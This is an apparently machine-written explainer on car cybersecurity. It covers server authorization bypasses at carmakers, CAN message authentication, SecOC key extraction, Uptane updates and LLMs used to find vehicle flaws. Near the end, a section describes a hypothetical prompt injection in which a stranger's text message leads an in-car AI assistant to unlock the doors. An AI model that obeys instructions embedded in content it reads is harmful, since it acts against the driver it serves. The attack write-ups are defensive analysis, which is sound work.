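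Equipment added after manufacture caused a larger problem later in the year. Dealers, mostly in Southern California, had been fitting an anti-theft system to new cars since 2017. Thieves can unlock at least 2.2 million of these cars over Bluetooth, according to UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* (2026). The system created the same weakness in cars from competing manufacturers, including Honda, Toyota, Mazda, Ford and Jeep. The vendor, Acrisure, released a fix on 20 July 2026. Unlocking a door is far less than control of the car's computers, but it gives a thief the physical access that a remote attacker lacks.

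New standards for the networks inside cars will not by themselves remove the last step of the attack chain. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (September 2026) reported seven previously unknown flaws in the next-generation standards for communication between a car's computers. The flaws could let an attacker take control of important driver-assistance functions. The researchers also found that the new rules for sending messages and handling errors kept every known security weakness of the older versions. An attacker would normally need access to the internal network first, so these findings make a strict gateway more valuable.

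### AI systems that search for vehicle flaws

The Leaf team spent more than a year on its research, according to CyberInsider. Much of that work was reading unfamiliar code and looking for mistakes, which AI models now do quickly. Japan's carmakers' association says the most advanced models have sharply increased the threat of car hacking (Delorme, 2026, *L'IA sait maintenant trouver les failles de votre voiture*). The carmakers want to lock their code more tightly in response. They also have a commercial interest in doing so, since locked software already makes repairs harder for independent garages, according to a Quebec ethics commission that Delorme cites.

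Direct measurements support at least part of the association's concern. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026) tested how well language models find known weaknesses in Autoware, the open-source driving software. The best configuration found about 35 of the 46 places in the code with a known weakness (76%) and did much better than conventional analysis tools. The test did not show whether an attacker could use these weaknesses.

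Establishing that requires running the software and triggering the flaw. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used a language model to prepare such tests for a full-scale driving system. The main obstacle was building the software faithfully and getting the suspect part to run, while devising the malicious input was less of a problem. This favours manufacturers, who have the source code and working test benches, over outsiders who have to start with salvaged parts.

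Defenders can use the same models before a car leaves the factory. Petrovic, Jeddou and Ben Fraj (2026), in *CyberLLM*, planted 47 flaws in nine control-unit programs written for the test. Fixed rules found 34% of the flaws. Adding a language model raised the figure to about 70%, which left about 14 flaws undetected, and produced no false alarms on the programs without planted flaws. Real control-unit software is larger and depends on code from many suppliers, so the detection rate there could be quite different.

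Finding a flaw early helps only if the repair reaches the cars. Upstream's *The Reality Check of AI-Turbocharged Vulnerabilities* points out that manufacturers may have to support several generations of control unit, supplier-owned components and systems that have been in production for 10 to 15 years. Some of the software also needs official approval. Upstream, which sells vehicle security services, expects AI to shorten the time from a flaw's discovery to a working attack. It cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and other widely used programs, many kinds of which also run in cars.

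*AI scares and excites cybersecurity professionals at WCX* (Baldwin, 2026) reports that vehicle security specialists at an industry conference expected their work to become both easier and harder. The PerfektBlue timetable suggests that the difficulty will be in getting repairs to carmakers. OpenSynergy had a repair within about four months, but some carmakers were still without it nine months later. Finding flaws faster does not shorten that delay, and it gives attackers more flaws to use in the meantime.

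### Is the danger exaggerated?

Researchers carried out every attack on a moving car described here. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026) argues that a remote hijacker would have to defeat several layers of security, and even then could probably not handle the car as a driver can. In its *Auto-ISAC Cybersecurity Summit Keynote*, NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, congratulated the industry on having "avoided major vehicle-related cyber incidents". Very few of the flaws confirmed in Wang and colleagues' competitions could cause an accident.

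Ordinary criminals also have little motive to drive a car remotely. TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* calls the usefulness of remote driving "virtually nonexistent", because the attacker can't see the road and could do little more than cause random harm. A thief wants the car undamaged, and a blackmailer can make money from stolen data with much less effort. Theft and spying will therefore probably remain far more common than attempts to crash a car.

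An attacker who wants to hurt people doesn't need to be able to drive the car well. Cutting the power in fast traffic may be enough, and researchers did that to a Jeep in 2015. Faulty updates have already had comparable effects without an attacker. Keith Barry of Consumer Reports describes a Volvo XC90 that crashed in May 2025 after an update affected its braking, and Jeeps that lost power on the road that October after another failed update. These failures show that new software can disable a moving car, though not that an outsider could get a malicious update past the signature checks.

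The absence of known attacks is also hard to interpret. A car without intrusion detection may keep no useful record of an attack, and Koscher and colleagues showed in 2010 that malicious code could erase itself after a crash. A large campaign would probably still have been noticed, so the absence of known attacks is decent evidence that such attacks have been rare. It is much weaker evidence that no state has found a flaw and is saving it for a conflict. NHTSA credited the absence of known attacks to the industry's security work, which includes finding and repairing flaws like those that these demonstrations exposed.

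Carscoops considers the shutdown of a whole fleet a more realistic threat than hijacking. Its example is a Norwegian investigation of Chinese-built electric buses, which found that the manufacturer kept remote access to some vehicle systems through a mobile connection. The authorities feared that someone could stop the buses, not steer them. Such an attacker would not need most of the skill that the Leaf team needed, because keeping the buses from starting would be enough. If a city lost its buses or police cars all at once, it would make little difference whether the attacker could also steer them.

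## Authorization bypass in the manufacturer's servers and apps

An attacker who can send commands through the manufacturer's servers doesn't need to break into the car if the car carries out those commands without checking them itself. Anyone who can get the servers to act on a false request gains part of the manufacturer's remote access. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) describes this access.

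An authorization bypass gets a system to carry out a request that it should have refused under its own rules. These flaws were the largest class in the competitions that Wang and colleagues ran. They typically let an attacker locate a car, lock or unlock it, start or stop its engine, and sound the horn. None of these commands steers the car, and most cars won't drive away after a remote start unless the key is present. But a stalker could still use them to find the car, and a thief could unlock it to steal what is inside.

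### Account tokens

When an owner logs in to the app, a login server returns a token, a string of characters that shows the login succeeded. The app attaches the token to each later request, so the owner doesn't have to enter a password every time they check the battery. Other servers treat a request with a valid token as coming from the owner.

Shah and Curry (2026), in *Hacking Two Automakers*, traced this process in the apps of two car brands. Both apps used ForgeRock, a commercial system for managing customer accounts. The login server required the app to complete a series of steps covering the account, the device and a one-time code. The server then opened a session, which the app exchanged for tokens. The tokens let the app request the car's location, mileage and door status, or send the car a command.

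The arrangement is safe only if the login server issues tokens to the right people and the vehicle servers check which cars each person may control. Shah (2026) writes in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* that it is "pretty much game over" once an attacker holds an owner's token.

Owners can also connect other companies' software to their cars, and a flaw in that software can have the same effect. David Colombo, a 19-year-old security specialist in Germany, said that flaws in a third-party program let him unlock doors and windows, start cars without keys and disable their security systems (Nicholas and Robertson, 2022, *Teen hacker says he’s found way to remotely control 25 Tesla EVs*).

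### Four failures on the server

Some servers check that a caller has logged in but not that the caller owns the car. *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry*, an earlier investigation by Curry and other researchers, describes how they could control Honda, Nissan, Infiniti and Acura cars using only the vehicle identification number, which anyone can read through the windscreen. The server should have checked whether the caller's account was linked to that car.

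A staff function can also be open to outsiders. Dealers have to connect a new car to its buyer's account, so their website can change who controls a car. Rivera, Curry, Rhinehart and colleagues (2024) found in *Hacking Kia* that anyone could register on Kia's dealer website in the same way as on its website for owners. The dealer functions rejected the access code that a dealer had emailed to a buyer, but accepted the credentials of a new account registered by the researchers, although they did not work for a dealer. With that account, the researchers could look up a car's owner, demote the owner to a secondary user and make themselves the primary one.

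Users can bypass a check that runs only in their browser, because they can alter the page. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry (2025) describes how he and Shah took over an employee's account on a Subaru staff portal and then met a prompt for a second login factor. They removed the prompt from the page and the portal worked normally, because the server did not require the second factor before returning data or carrying out commands.

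A failure in the login server has the widest reach. An attacker who controls that server can obtain a valid token for any customer, and the vehicle servers will accept it. Ownership checks that work correctly still let the attacker in, because the request comes from the account of the car's real owner. Shah and Curry found this failure at the two brands in 2026.

### The login servers of two brands

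The two researchers had previously found ways to control cars from ten brands, including Honda, Ford and Porsche, but never from these two brands. They published their work on 7 November 2026 and left out the two brands' names at the companies' request. Their two write-ups describe separate attacks, one on American systems and one on Australian systems.

ForgeRock's software includes a console for administrators, with its own password. In its security guide, the company tells operators to remove or protect the console before customers use the system. The American servers still had the console, with its default password, according to The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026). A filter in front of the servers blocked outside requests for the console. But the filter and the servers interpreted some web addresses differently, so the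 researchers could write a request that the filter classed as harmless and the servers passed to the console.

The console lets administrators schedule small programs, and Shah and Curry used this to run their own code on the login server. From there they could reach the customer records, which the filter had also blocked from outside. They changed the email address and password of a test account, logged in through the ordinary app and received normal tokens. With the car's owner standing beside it, they unlocked the doors and started the engine, then turned it off and locked the car again.

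An owner would have been unlikely to notice. The Hacker News reports that changing the password did not log the owner out of the app, and that the researchers could send the account's alerts to their own phone instead of the owner's.

The Australian attack, which the researchers worked on in July 2026, could start from a number plate, because public registration websites in Australia convert a plate into a vehicle identification number. Shah, who owned a car of the brand, found an internal staff tool that anyone could open. The code of its login page contained the keys to many of the tool's functions, including one that could be used to find the owner's account and email address from the identification number. The tool could also add a second user to an account and generate remote access codes, but none of this let the researchers operate a car.

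The researchers needed the login system for that, and they spent two weeks studying it. They found administrator credentials for the identity server, meant for a test system, in the code of another public web page. This server also had a filter, which they also bypassed. A badly configured second-factor step then let them take over accounts and unlock cars, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*.

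Shah thinks the company probably knew how fragile the server was and relied on the filter because it had some business reason to keep the server online, though he can't know this from outside. In both countries, a filter was the main barrier between the public internet and administrative functions that customers never use. Such a filter fails as soon as someone finds an address it doesn't cover.

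### What the researchers tested and what they inferred

Shah and Curry sent commands only to cars they owned or had permission to use, and they ran the complete American attack only on American accounts and cars. Their claim about everyone else's accounts is an inference, but a strong one, because they controlled the servers that managed those accounts and nothing in the method depended on the particular customer.

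The inference from access to accounts to control of cars is somewhat weaker, because some customers have no connected car and the available commands depend on the model and the subscription. The researchers say that the two attacks together would have let them unlock and start cars in Australia, the United States and Canada. The claim about Canada seems to be based on the reach of the shared systems, since the researchers did not run the complete American attack on a Canadian car. The Tom's Hardware headline about "all net-connected vehicles" from the two makers presents the inference as a fact.

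Both companies fixed the American systems within about two hours of the report and replaced the affected credentials. Shah does not say when he reported the Australian flaws or when the company fixed them, as Mascellino points out.

The American test was in February. If the researchers reported the weakness soon afterwards, the company had several months to look for similar ones in Australia before the researchers began work there in July. Repairing a weakness within two hours is impressive, but it closes only one route on one set of servers, and someone still has to check every other country's systems for the same mistake.

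Neither write-up reports criminal use of the flaws or mentions whether anyone looked for it. Such use would be hard to detect from vehicle commands alone, because a stolen account produces the same kind of command as a genuine one. Unexplained changes to customers' email addresses would be a better sign.

### Subaru, Kia and a dealer portal

Three earlier attacks needed less technical work, and all went through systems for staff or dealers. In *How I hacked over 1,000 car dealerships across the US*, Eaton Zveare (2025) describes a platform shared by an unnamed carmaker's American dealers. Dealership employees needed an invitation to register, but the server did not verify it. The server also did not check who was entitled to create accounts, so Zveare could create a national administrator account. According to CyberInsider, he reached the hidden user-management page by altering the portal's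 code in his browser.

| | Subaru, November 2024 | Kia, June 2024 | Dealer portal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker had to know | The owner's surname and postcode, email address, phone number or number plate | The number plate | The owner's name |
| Check that failed | The server reset staff passwords without confirmation, and only the browser enforced the second factor | The server let anyone register as a dealer | The server did not verify invitations or the right to create administrators |
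| Powers over the car | Locate, lock, unlock, start, stop | Locate, lock, unlock, start, stop, sound the horn; view cameras on some models | Locate, unlock, start |
| Other data within reach | A year of location history, billing details, emergency contacts | The owner's name, phone number, email and home address | Dealers' sales, finance and customer records |
| Cars used in the tests | Curry's mother's car and a friend's car | A rented car | A friend's car |
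| Time from report to repair | About 16 hours | About nine weeks | Within a week |

Curry could not get past the authorization checks in Subaru's customer app, so he looked for staff systems, which he expected to have broader powers. Support workers must be able to help any customer who calls, and dealers to register any car that comes in. *Hacking Subaru* notes that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without raising suspicion. An outsider who takes over that employee's account can do the same.

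In all three cases the attackers gave themselves access to the car instead of stealing the owner's login. At Subaru they added themselves as authorized users. At Kia and on the dealer portal they reassigned the car to a new account. The vehicle servers' access checks then worked correctly, but they relied on ownership records that now listed the attacker's account. The security of a per-vehicle check therefore depends on the controls over who can edit those records.

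The dealer portal also let an administrator act as any other user, such as the owner of a dealership. According to InfoconDB's *Unexpected Connections*, this made all the two-factor login systems ineffective, because the administrator never had to log in as the person they were impersonating.

Here too, the researchers partly inferred the full reach of their attacks. Zveare believes his method would have worked on any of the carmaker's models since 2012 with a standard telematics unit, according to SecurityWeek's *Flaws in Major Automaker’s Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft*, but he transferred only a friend's car. Curry and Shah concluded that Subaru's portal covered nearly every connected car in the United States, Canada and Japan. They tested for hidden safeguards by unlocking a friend's car with her permission, and found none.

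Rivera and colleagues list many Kia models and the commands that would have worked on each. An attacker could have locked or unlocked every listed model from 2022 to 2025. For most of the 2018 models, the attacker could have done no more than locate the car. So the same flaw became more serious as Kia added remote functions to its cars. The attack worked on cars with the right hardware whether or not they had an active subscription to the connected service.

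Kia took far longer than the others to repair its flaw. It replied within three days that it was investigating, but the researchers sent several reminders before it told them on 14 August that it had fixed the flaw. The repair may have required a larger redesign than Subaru's. Kia had also had an earlier warning. The Daily Swig's *Grand hack auto* reported a flaw in its dealer portal that let an attacker register an account and link it to any car. About two years later, the group that discovered that flaw returned to Kia and found another way to do much the same thing.

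In these cases, a few people working from outside, some for only a day or two, could gain control over cars from several large manufacturers. The cases can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are, because researchers write about the companies they got into and leave out those whose servers withstood the same attempts.

### What would have stopped the 2026 attack

If the server had checked whether the user was allowed to control the car, it would have stopped the attacks that needed only an identification number. This check takes little work to add, because the manufacturer already records who may control each car. It would not have helped in the 2026 case, because the researchers had logged in as the car's owner.

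A secret that the login server neither stores nor resets might have helped. Subaru's app, for example, sends a PIN with an unlock command, but the company's staff portal displayed customers' PINs, so an intruder there could have read them. An extra secret helps only if an attacker has to break into a separate system to get it, and customers who forget theirs will need a secure way to replace it.

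Least privilege means that each employee and each program has only the rights its work requires. On the dealer portal, a manufacturer could limit employees to their own dealership's customers and require the buyer's approval before a car changes accounts. These restrictions would have made a false dealer account much less dangerous, although Zveare's false administrator account would still have been a danger. They would also slow service, particularly when a customer has lost access to their account or a previous owner doesn't respond.

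Applying least privilege to administrators would have stopped the American attack of 2026 near its start. If the companies had removed the console, or made it reachable only from an internal network, outsiders could not have tried the default password. A strong password would also have kept them out. In Australia, the company could have kept the staff tool off the public internet and the administrator credentials out of public code. However, a login server must be able to issue tokens for every customer, so restricting access to it makes it harder to take over but doesn't reduce what an attacker can do afterward.

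Alerts to the owner can shorten an attack, though they don't prevent it. Subaru's system sent no message when Curry and Shah added themselves to their friend's car and unlocked it, and owners of Kia cars weren't notified of changes either. An alert about a new user would have given those owners a chance to object. Ordinary alerts would have failed in the 2026 case because the attackers could redirect them. A notice sent to the previous email address by a system outside the login server's control could have reached the owner. So could a message on the car's screen, although the owner might not see it until the next drive. Manufacturers would have to limit such messages to important changes, since people soon stop reading alerts if they get one for every unlock.

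The strongest protection against a compromised login server is a second check in the vehicle, so that the car accepts commands only from phones that someone has approved from inside it with the key present. Tesla's signed commands work on a similar principle, with the exceptions described earlier. With this check in the 2026 case, Shah and Curry's tokens would still have got their request to the car, but the car would have refused to unlock because their phone was not on its approved list. The check works only if an attacker can't add a phone to that list through the same account or servers.

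Requiring confirmation in the car also has drawbacks. An owner who has lost both phone and key can no longer call the manufacturer to have the door opened, unless the manufacturer keeps an exception, which an attacker might also exploit. Confirmation also doesn't protect data that has already left the car. Subaru's portal held about 1,600 locations for Curry's mother's car from a single year, accurate to within five metres, and an intruder could have read them without sending the car a command.

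## Authorization inside the vehicle

A command inside the car takes effect only if a control unit acts on it. Ideally, the control unit would first check which part of the car sent the command and whether that part is allowed to send it. Most of the protections that carmakers have added check the sender's identity. Whether the sender is allowed to give the command often depends just on whether it holds a key.

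### Message authentication on CAN

Basic CAN doesn't check who sent a message, and thieves exploit this to steal cars. motors.mega.mu's *Thieves Are Stealing Toyotas in Minutes Using a Simple Headlight Hack* (2025) describes how they reach the bus through exposed wiring. A signal-blocking pouch for the key, which prevents relay attacks, doesn't help because the thieves bypass the key. In some markets, Toyota offers a guard for the wiring in the wheel well. An add-on gateway that blocks the attack costs more than $500.

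A message authentication code (MAC) lets the receiver check that a message came from a holder of a secret key. The sender calculates a short tag from the message and the key, then attaches the tag to the message. The receiver uses the same key to repeat the calculation and drops the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid tag for a new message but can replay a genuine message with its tag.

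*Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (Krishnamoorthy and Nandha, 2026) tested such a replay on a laboratory bus. One node sent another an engine command every 10 milliseconds, requesting 75% torque during motorway acceleration and none during braking in the city. A separate device without a key recorded ten of the motorway commands and replayed them during braking. An unprotected receiver acted on all ten. A MAC alone would not have stopped them, because a recorded message keeps its valid tag.

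A freshness counter lets the receiver reject replayed messages. The sender numbers its messages and includes the number in the calculation of the tag, and the receiver accepts only numbers higher than the last one it accepted. To save space, the message carries only the last digits of the number. For example, if messages carry two digits and the receiver last accepted message 4,199, an attacker might replay message 4,150, which carries "50". The receiver takes the next number above 4,199 that ends in 50, which is 4,250, and calculates the tag for that. The replayed tag was calculated with 4,150, so the two don't match and the receiver drops the message.

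Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's design does the same in binary, with a 48-bit counter of which the message carries the last 16 bits. If L is the last accepted number and c₀ combines the upper bits of L with the 16 bits received, the receiver uses

c = c₀ if c₀ > L, and otherwise c = c₀ + 2¹⁶

With this protection, the receiver rejected all ten replays and accepted all 32,978 genuine commands. The receiver checks the order of messages but not their age, so an attacker can still delay a message and have it accepted if no newer one has arrived first.

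The tag and the counter take up space, and an older CAN message has room for only eight bytes of data. Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), the standard that most protected CAN networks use, therefore shortens the tag to 24 or 28 bits in its common profiles, although its specification cites 64 bits as sufficient. A random guess at a 24-bit tag succeeds about once in 16.8 million attempts, or once in two days at 100 attempts a second. One forged torque command among a hundred genuine ones a second would do little, but a single forged unlock command would be enough for a thief, unless the control unit reacts to the millions of failed attempts before it. The newer CAN FD has room for 64 bytes, and Krishnamoorthy and Nandha use a full 128-bit tag. Their protected message occupies the bus about 2.5 times as long as the command alone would.

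The counter must also survive a power loss, or an attacker could reset it and replay old messages. In Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's design, each side stores a number higher than any it has used and resumes from there after a restart. If the receiver restarts alone, it can reject up to 1,536 genuine messages before the sender's count catches up. At 100 messages a second, it would ignore real torque commands for about 15 seconds, which could be dangerous in traffic. Storing the number more often would cut the delay to about a quarter of a second but wear out the memory sooner. Both nodes ran on one chip with one power supply, so the bench test did not include a receiver restarting alone.

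### What a shared key doesn't prove

Many control units often need to read the same CAN message, so all of them need the key that verifies its authentication tag. Any of them can then forge the message, because the tag identifies the sender only as one of the units with the key. If the infotainment system holds the wheel-speed key so that it can raise the volume at high speed, an attacker who takes it over can send false wheel speeds to every other unit with that key.

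Newer network protections have the same weakness. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) examines it in MACsec, which protects Ethernet links, and in CANsec, its counterpart for the next generation of CAN. The real sender may detect a forged message in its name and could broadcast a warning. But an attacker could also broadcast false warnings to make the other units reject genuine messages.

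Carmakers can limit the damage by using a separate key for each kind of message and giving each key to as few units as possible. A gateway can also reject a wheel-speed message that arrives from the infotainment network, even if its authentication tag is valid. This is an authorization check because it depends on which messages the sender is allowed to send.

### False services in SOME/IP

SOME/IP is the most widely used middleware for connecting services over a car's Ethernet network. BMW proposed it in 2011 and the industry consortium AUTOSAR adopted it in 2014, according to *SISSA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024). A program that provides a service, such as reporting the distance to the car ahead, broadcasts an offer. A program that needs the data replies with a subscription, and the provider confirms it.

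The protocol has no built-in way to check an offer. A malicious program already inside the car can offer the same service as the real one, and other programs may subscribe to it instead. It can also withdraw the real service's offer by sending a message in that service's name. The programs that receive the false data are working as designed, so removing memory errors from them would not help.

Standard internet security protocols are poorly suited to communication inside a vehicle. *Building Automotive Security on Internet Standards* (Salomon, Mueller et al., 2025) points out that MACsec authenticates devices, but one central computer may run dozens of services. TLS, the protocol that secures websites, can authenticate individual services but can't protect messages sent to several receivers at once, which make up 75% of a car's control traffic.

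Researchers have proposed several schemes to secure SOME/IP. Iorio and colleagues add a handshake in which each side proves its identity. Zelle and colleagues use a server in the car to validate discovery messages, and Lee and colleagues use an in-car server to issue tickets that permit a subscription. According to Salomon and colleagues, these schemes rely on certificates installed in advance, so adding one service can mean updating every program that communicates with it. They also judge that none of the schemes explicitly authorizes service discovery or subscription.

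One scheme uses DNSSEC, the signed version of the internet's name directory, with a private section for each car. The supplier of a service creates its keys, and the manufacturer signs a directory entry that links the public key to that service in that particular car. The car keeps a copy of the entry for use offline. At startup, the provider includes a random number in its offer. The subscriber signs that number and sends it back with a random number of its own, which the provider signs in return. Each side checks the other's signature against the directory. The provider can also use the directory names for authorization, by refusing subscribers whose names fall outside the group it serves. Someone who steals one service's key can misuse it only in the car it came from.

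Salomon and colleagues emulated a car with 212 providers and 448 subscribers. The network's average startup time rose from 1.05 to 1.23 seconds, which a driver would hardly notice. Setting up one subscription took 226 milliseconds on average, exceeding their limit of 200. They attribute the excess mainly to running 660 programs on one desktop computer, and smaller setups stayed well below the limit. However, Salomon and colleagues did not test the scheme on automotive hardware. The scheme also lets a carmaker permit unprotected connections when a directory entry is missing. An attacker could try to force the car into that mode, and the scheme has no defence against this.

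Another approach is intrusion detection. Liu and colleagues trained models that identified every attack in their test data without error. But they generated the data themselves, using a handful of known attack types, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would detect an unfamiliar attack in a real car.

### Diagnostic access

Workshops need commands that the car's own parts rarely send, such as one to install software on a control unit. Some of these commands change the car's security settings. According to Toyota's service bulletin *ECU Security Key Writing* (2020), certain replacement control units can't communicate on the vehicle's network until someone writes the security key to them. A person who misuses the diagnostic connection may therefore be able to change what the car accepts later, much as a person with a dealer account can change who controls a car on the manufacturer's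 servers.

A control unit commonly issues a challenge before it accepts a protected command from a workshop tool. It sends the tool a random number, and the tool has to return an answer calculated from that number and a secret. If the same secret works for every car of a model, anyone who extracts it from one tool or control unit can use it on all of them. Certificates for individual workshops are safer because the manufacturer can let them expire, but independent garages then depend on the manufacturer to issue them.

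Melching and Hogan (2024), in *My car, My keys*, showed how a weak check on diagnostic commands can defeat a MAC. They studied the power steering unit of a 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime. Hackaday's *Extracting SecOC Keys from a 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024) describes the car as one of the first with SecOC. Each car has its own SecOC key, and listening in while a workshop replaces a part doesn't reveal it. The researchers first extracted the unit's software by disturbing its hardware at the right moment, a method that would be impractical to repeat on every car.

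The researchers found an easier way through the software. The unit accepted new code over the diagnostic connection and checked it only with a MAC. A device that can check a MAC must hold the secret needed to create one, so the researchers could make the unit accept their own program. That program read out the SecOC key, which the unit kept in ordinary memory. They could then send messages that the car accepted as genuine. Repeating the attack on another car requires only regular diagnostic commands.

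Two changes would have made this much harder. A digital signature uses a private key to sign and a different, public key to check, so the steering unit would have contained nothing that helps to forge code. A hardware security module, a protected chip that uses keys without releasing them, would have kept the SecOC key out of reach. Toyota has since fitted such modules in newer models. According to *Toyota's Sword in Rock situation*, optskug's collection of owners' reports, the known extraction methods generally don't work on them. In August 2026, however, one owner published altered software that makes a particular steering unit skip the SecOC check. Protecting the key does little good if an attacker can make the software skip the check. Failed attempts have left some steering units beyond repair.

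### Signed updates and Uptane

Anyone who steals the private key used to sign updates can sign malicious software for every car that trusts that key. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the software is meant for a particular car or is up to date, so an attacker could deliver an old, genuinely signed version with a known flaw.

Uptane, an open framework developed by New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute, addresses both problems by dividing the work between two repositories. The image repository holds all approved software and a signed list of each file's size and digital fingerprint. This list changes only when there is new software, so the manufacturer can keep its most important keys offline. The director repository decides which software each car should install. It has to respond to each car, so its keys are online and easier to steal.

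An update then proceeds in four steps:

1. The car tells the director which software each control unit is running.
2. The director returns signed instructions for that car.
3. The car's main update computer fetches the signed list from the image repository and checks that the software named in the instructions appears there with the same size and fingerprint.
4. The control unit installs the software only if everything matches and the version is not older than the one it has.

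Each repository also divides signing among four roles. The targets role signs the fingerprints. The snapshot role signs a record of which lists belong together, so that an attacker can't combine an old list with a new one. The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of what is current, which exposes an attempt to withhold updates. The root role names the keys for the other three roles and can replace a stolen key. A manufacturer can require several people to sign for the most sensitive roles.

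| What the attacker controls | What they can do |
|---|---|
| The director's keys | Choose among genuine software, for example an incompatible combination, or withhold updates |
| The image repository's keys | Approve malicious software, but not instruct any car to install it |
| The director's keys and a computer inside the car | Install malicious software on simple control units that check only the director's signature |
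| Both sets of keys | Install malicious software on any control unit |

The Kaspersky testers who took over a manufacturer's telematics servers would have been in roughly the position described in the first row. They could have disrupted cars but not installed their own software. The division requires the manufacturer to run two systems and keep them consistent, and it loses its value if the same administrator account can reach both. Uptane also can't detect malicious code that someone added before the manufacturer signed the software, or accidental errors in it.

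### One key for 2.2 million alarms

A device added after the sale can undo these protections if installers connect it directly to the locks and the ignition. One example is KARR, Acrisure's dealer-fitted anti-theft system. According to UC San Diego, all the devices used the same key, so once the researchers had worked it out, they could command any of the cars from up to five yards away. They could unlock the doors and prevent the engine from starting, but they could not stop a running engine.

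In effect, the device checked whether a phone knew the KARR key, which doesn't prove that its user owns the car. If each device had a different key, a stolen key would have worked on only one car. The researchers also recommend that a new phone connect only after someone presses a button inside the car, which a thief outside can't do.

The weakness was avoidable. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, tested six such products and found robust security in three. A fourth, from Rockledge, appears to lack replay protection, so an attacker who is nearby when the driver uses it could record the exchange and play it back later. Rockledge had not confirmed this finding when the university announced it.

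The researchers told KARR about the flaw on 21 January 2025, and the update for all affected cars came 18 months later. Owners have to install it themselves through an app. Many don't know they have the device, because it stays active even if the buyer declined to pay for it. KARR said it had not seen anyone use the flaw to break into or steal a car (DeGeurin, 2026, *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*). This is only mildly reassuring, because a door unlocked by Bluetooth shows no damage and the owner may never learn how the thief got in.

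### When the owner breaks the rule

In the cases so far, someone acted against the owner, but an owner can also bypass a car's authorization. In 2023, three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin and an independent researcher briefly disturbed the power supply of a Tesla's infotainment processor so that it skipped an instruction and accepted their altered code. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* reports that the method could unlock paid upgrades, including heated rear seats. The Washington Times (2023) quoted one of the students, Christian Werling, as saying "we're actually the insider, we own the car".

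Heating the seats without paying is still an authorization bypass, because the car's rules forbid it. But the rule protects Tesla's income, and the person who breaks it owns the hardware. The term therefore means that someone broke a rule, but doesn't indicate whether the rule was fair or who was harmed. A threat assessment that lists "unauthorized feature activation" next to "unauthorized unlocking" should state whose interests each one affects.

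In a South Korean case from October 2026, police in Seoul referred 80 Tesla owners to prosecutors for using add-on devices to activate Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in cars for which South Korea had not approved it. *Schwarzfahrer: Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre* (Schock, 2026) reports that the owners face up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, and that police knew of no accidents caused by the devices. *South Korea Is Cracking Down On Tesla Users Using This Dangerous Mod* (Loynds, 2026) reports 80 arrests, but Schock says police arrested none of the owners. Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers* adds that the suspects exchanged advice on hiding the activation from the car's logs.

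The Toyota research is harder to classify. Melching and Hogan wanted owners to be able to run openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that needs to send steering messages. The owner consents, and no one loses a payment. But any device that holds the extracted key can steer the car, so an attacker who takes over the openpilot device can steer it too. The steering unit can't distinguish the owner's messages from an attacker's because both carry valid tags.

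Carmakers could reduce the conflict by letting owners approve an outside device with its own limited key and revoke that key later. The car could then accept small steering corrections from the device and refuse any other command. The manufacturer would have to decide how far to trust equipment it hasn't tested, and might be blamed for a crash.

### An assistant that acts for the driver

An in-car AI assistant raises the opposite problem, in which the driver is authorized to give a command but didn't give it. In a hypothetical car, the assistant can read out messages and operate the doors. While parked, the driver asks for a summary of new messages, one of which is from a stranger and includes an instruction to unlock the doors. The assistant's language model receives both the driver's request and the stranger's message as text and may fail to keep them apart, so it could follow the instruction.

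The assistant's command would pass every check described above. The assistant is a genuine program with a valid certificate, the command carries a correct tag and a fresh counter, and the driver is allowed to unlock the car. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them.

Whether this counts as an authorization bypass depends on how the manufacturer wrote the rule. If the rule lets the assistant unlock the doors, the car followed it and the rule is at fault, but if the assistant may unlock them only at the driver's request, the car should have kept them locked. The second rule is better but harder to enforce, because the door control unit receives only the assistant's command, with no record of what prompted it.

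The most dependable remedy is to give the assistant fewer powers than the driver. The car could limit an assistant that reads messages from strangers to reversible actions, such as changing the temperature. Unlocking could require a press on a physical button whose signal the assistant can't send. Software could also withdraw the assistant's access to vehicle commands while it handles outside text. These limits make the assistant less convenient, particularly for drivers who use voice control because they can't easily reach the buttons. A spoken confirmation would be easier for them, but it protects the car only if a separate program handles both the question and the answer, since a misled assistant could report a "yes" that the driver never gave.

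## False data fed to the vehicle's sensors and receivers

Sensor data falsification, also called spoofing, means feeding false signals or messages to a vehicle in use. The car's software works as its developers intended, but it has incorrect information about the road. In training data poisoning, the attacker instead alters the examples used to train a driving model, so the model behaves incorrectly even when the vehicle's sensors are accurate.

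A spoofing attack ends when the attacker switches off the transmitter or someone removes the deceptive object, but a poisoned model stays faulty in every car that runs it until the manufacturer replaces it. Some writers call both "data poisoning". *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists a 2024 review that uses the term for attacks on a vehicle's positioning and perception data. Those attacks are spoofing if the car is in use and its models are sound.

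### Adding and removing LiDAR points

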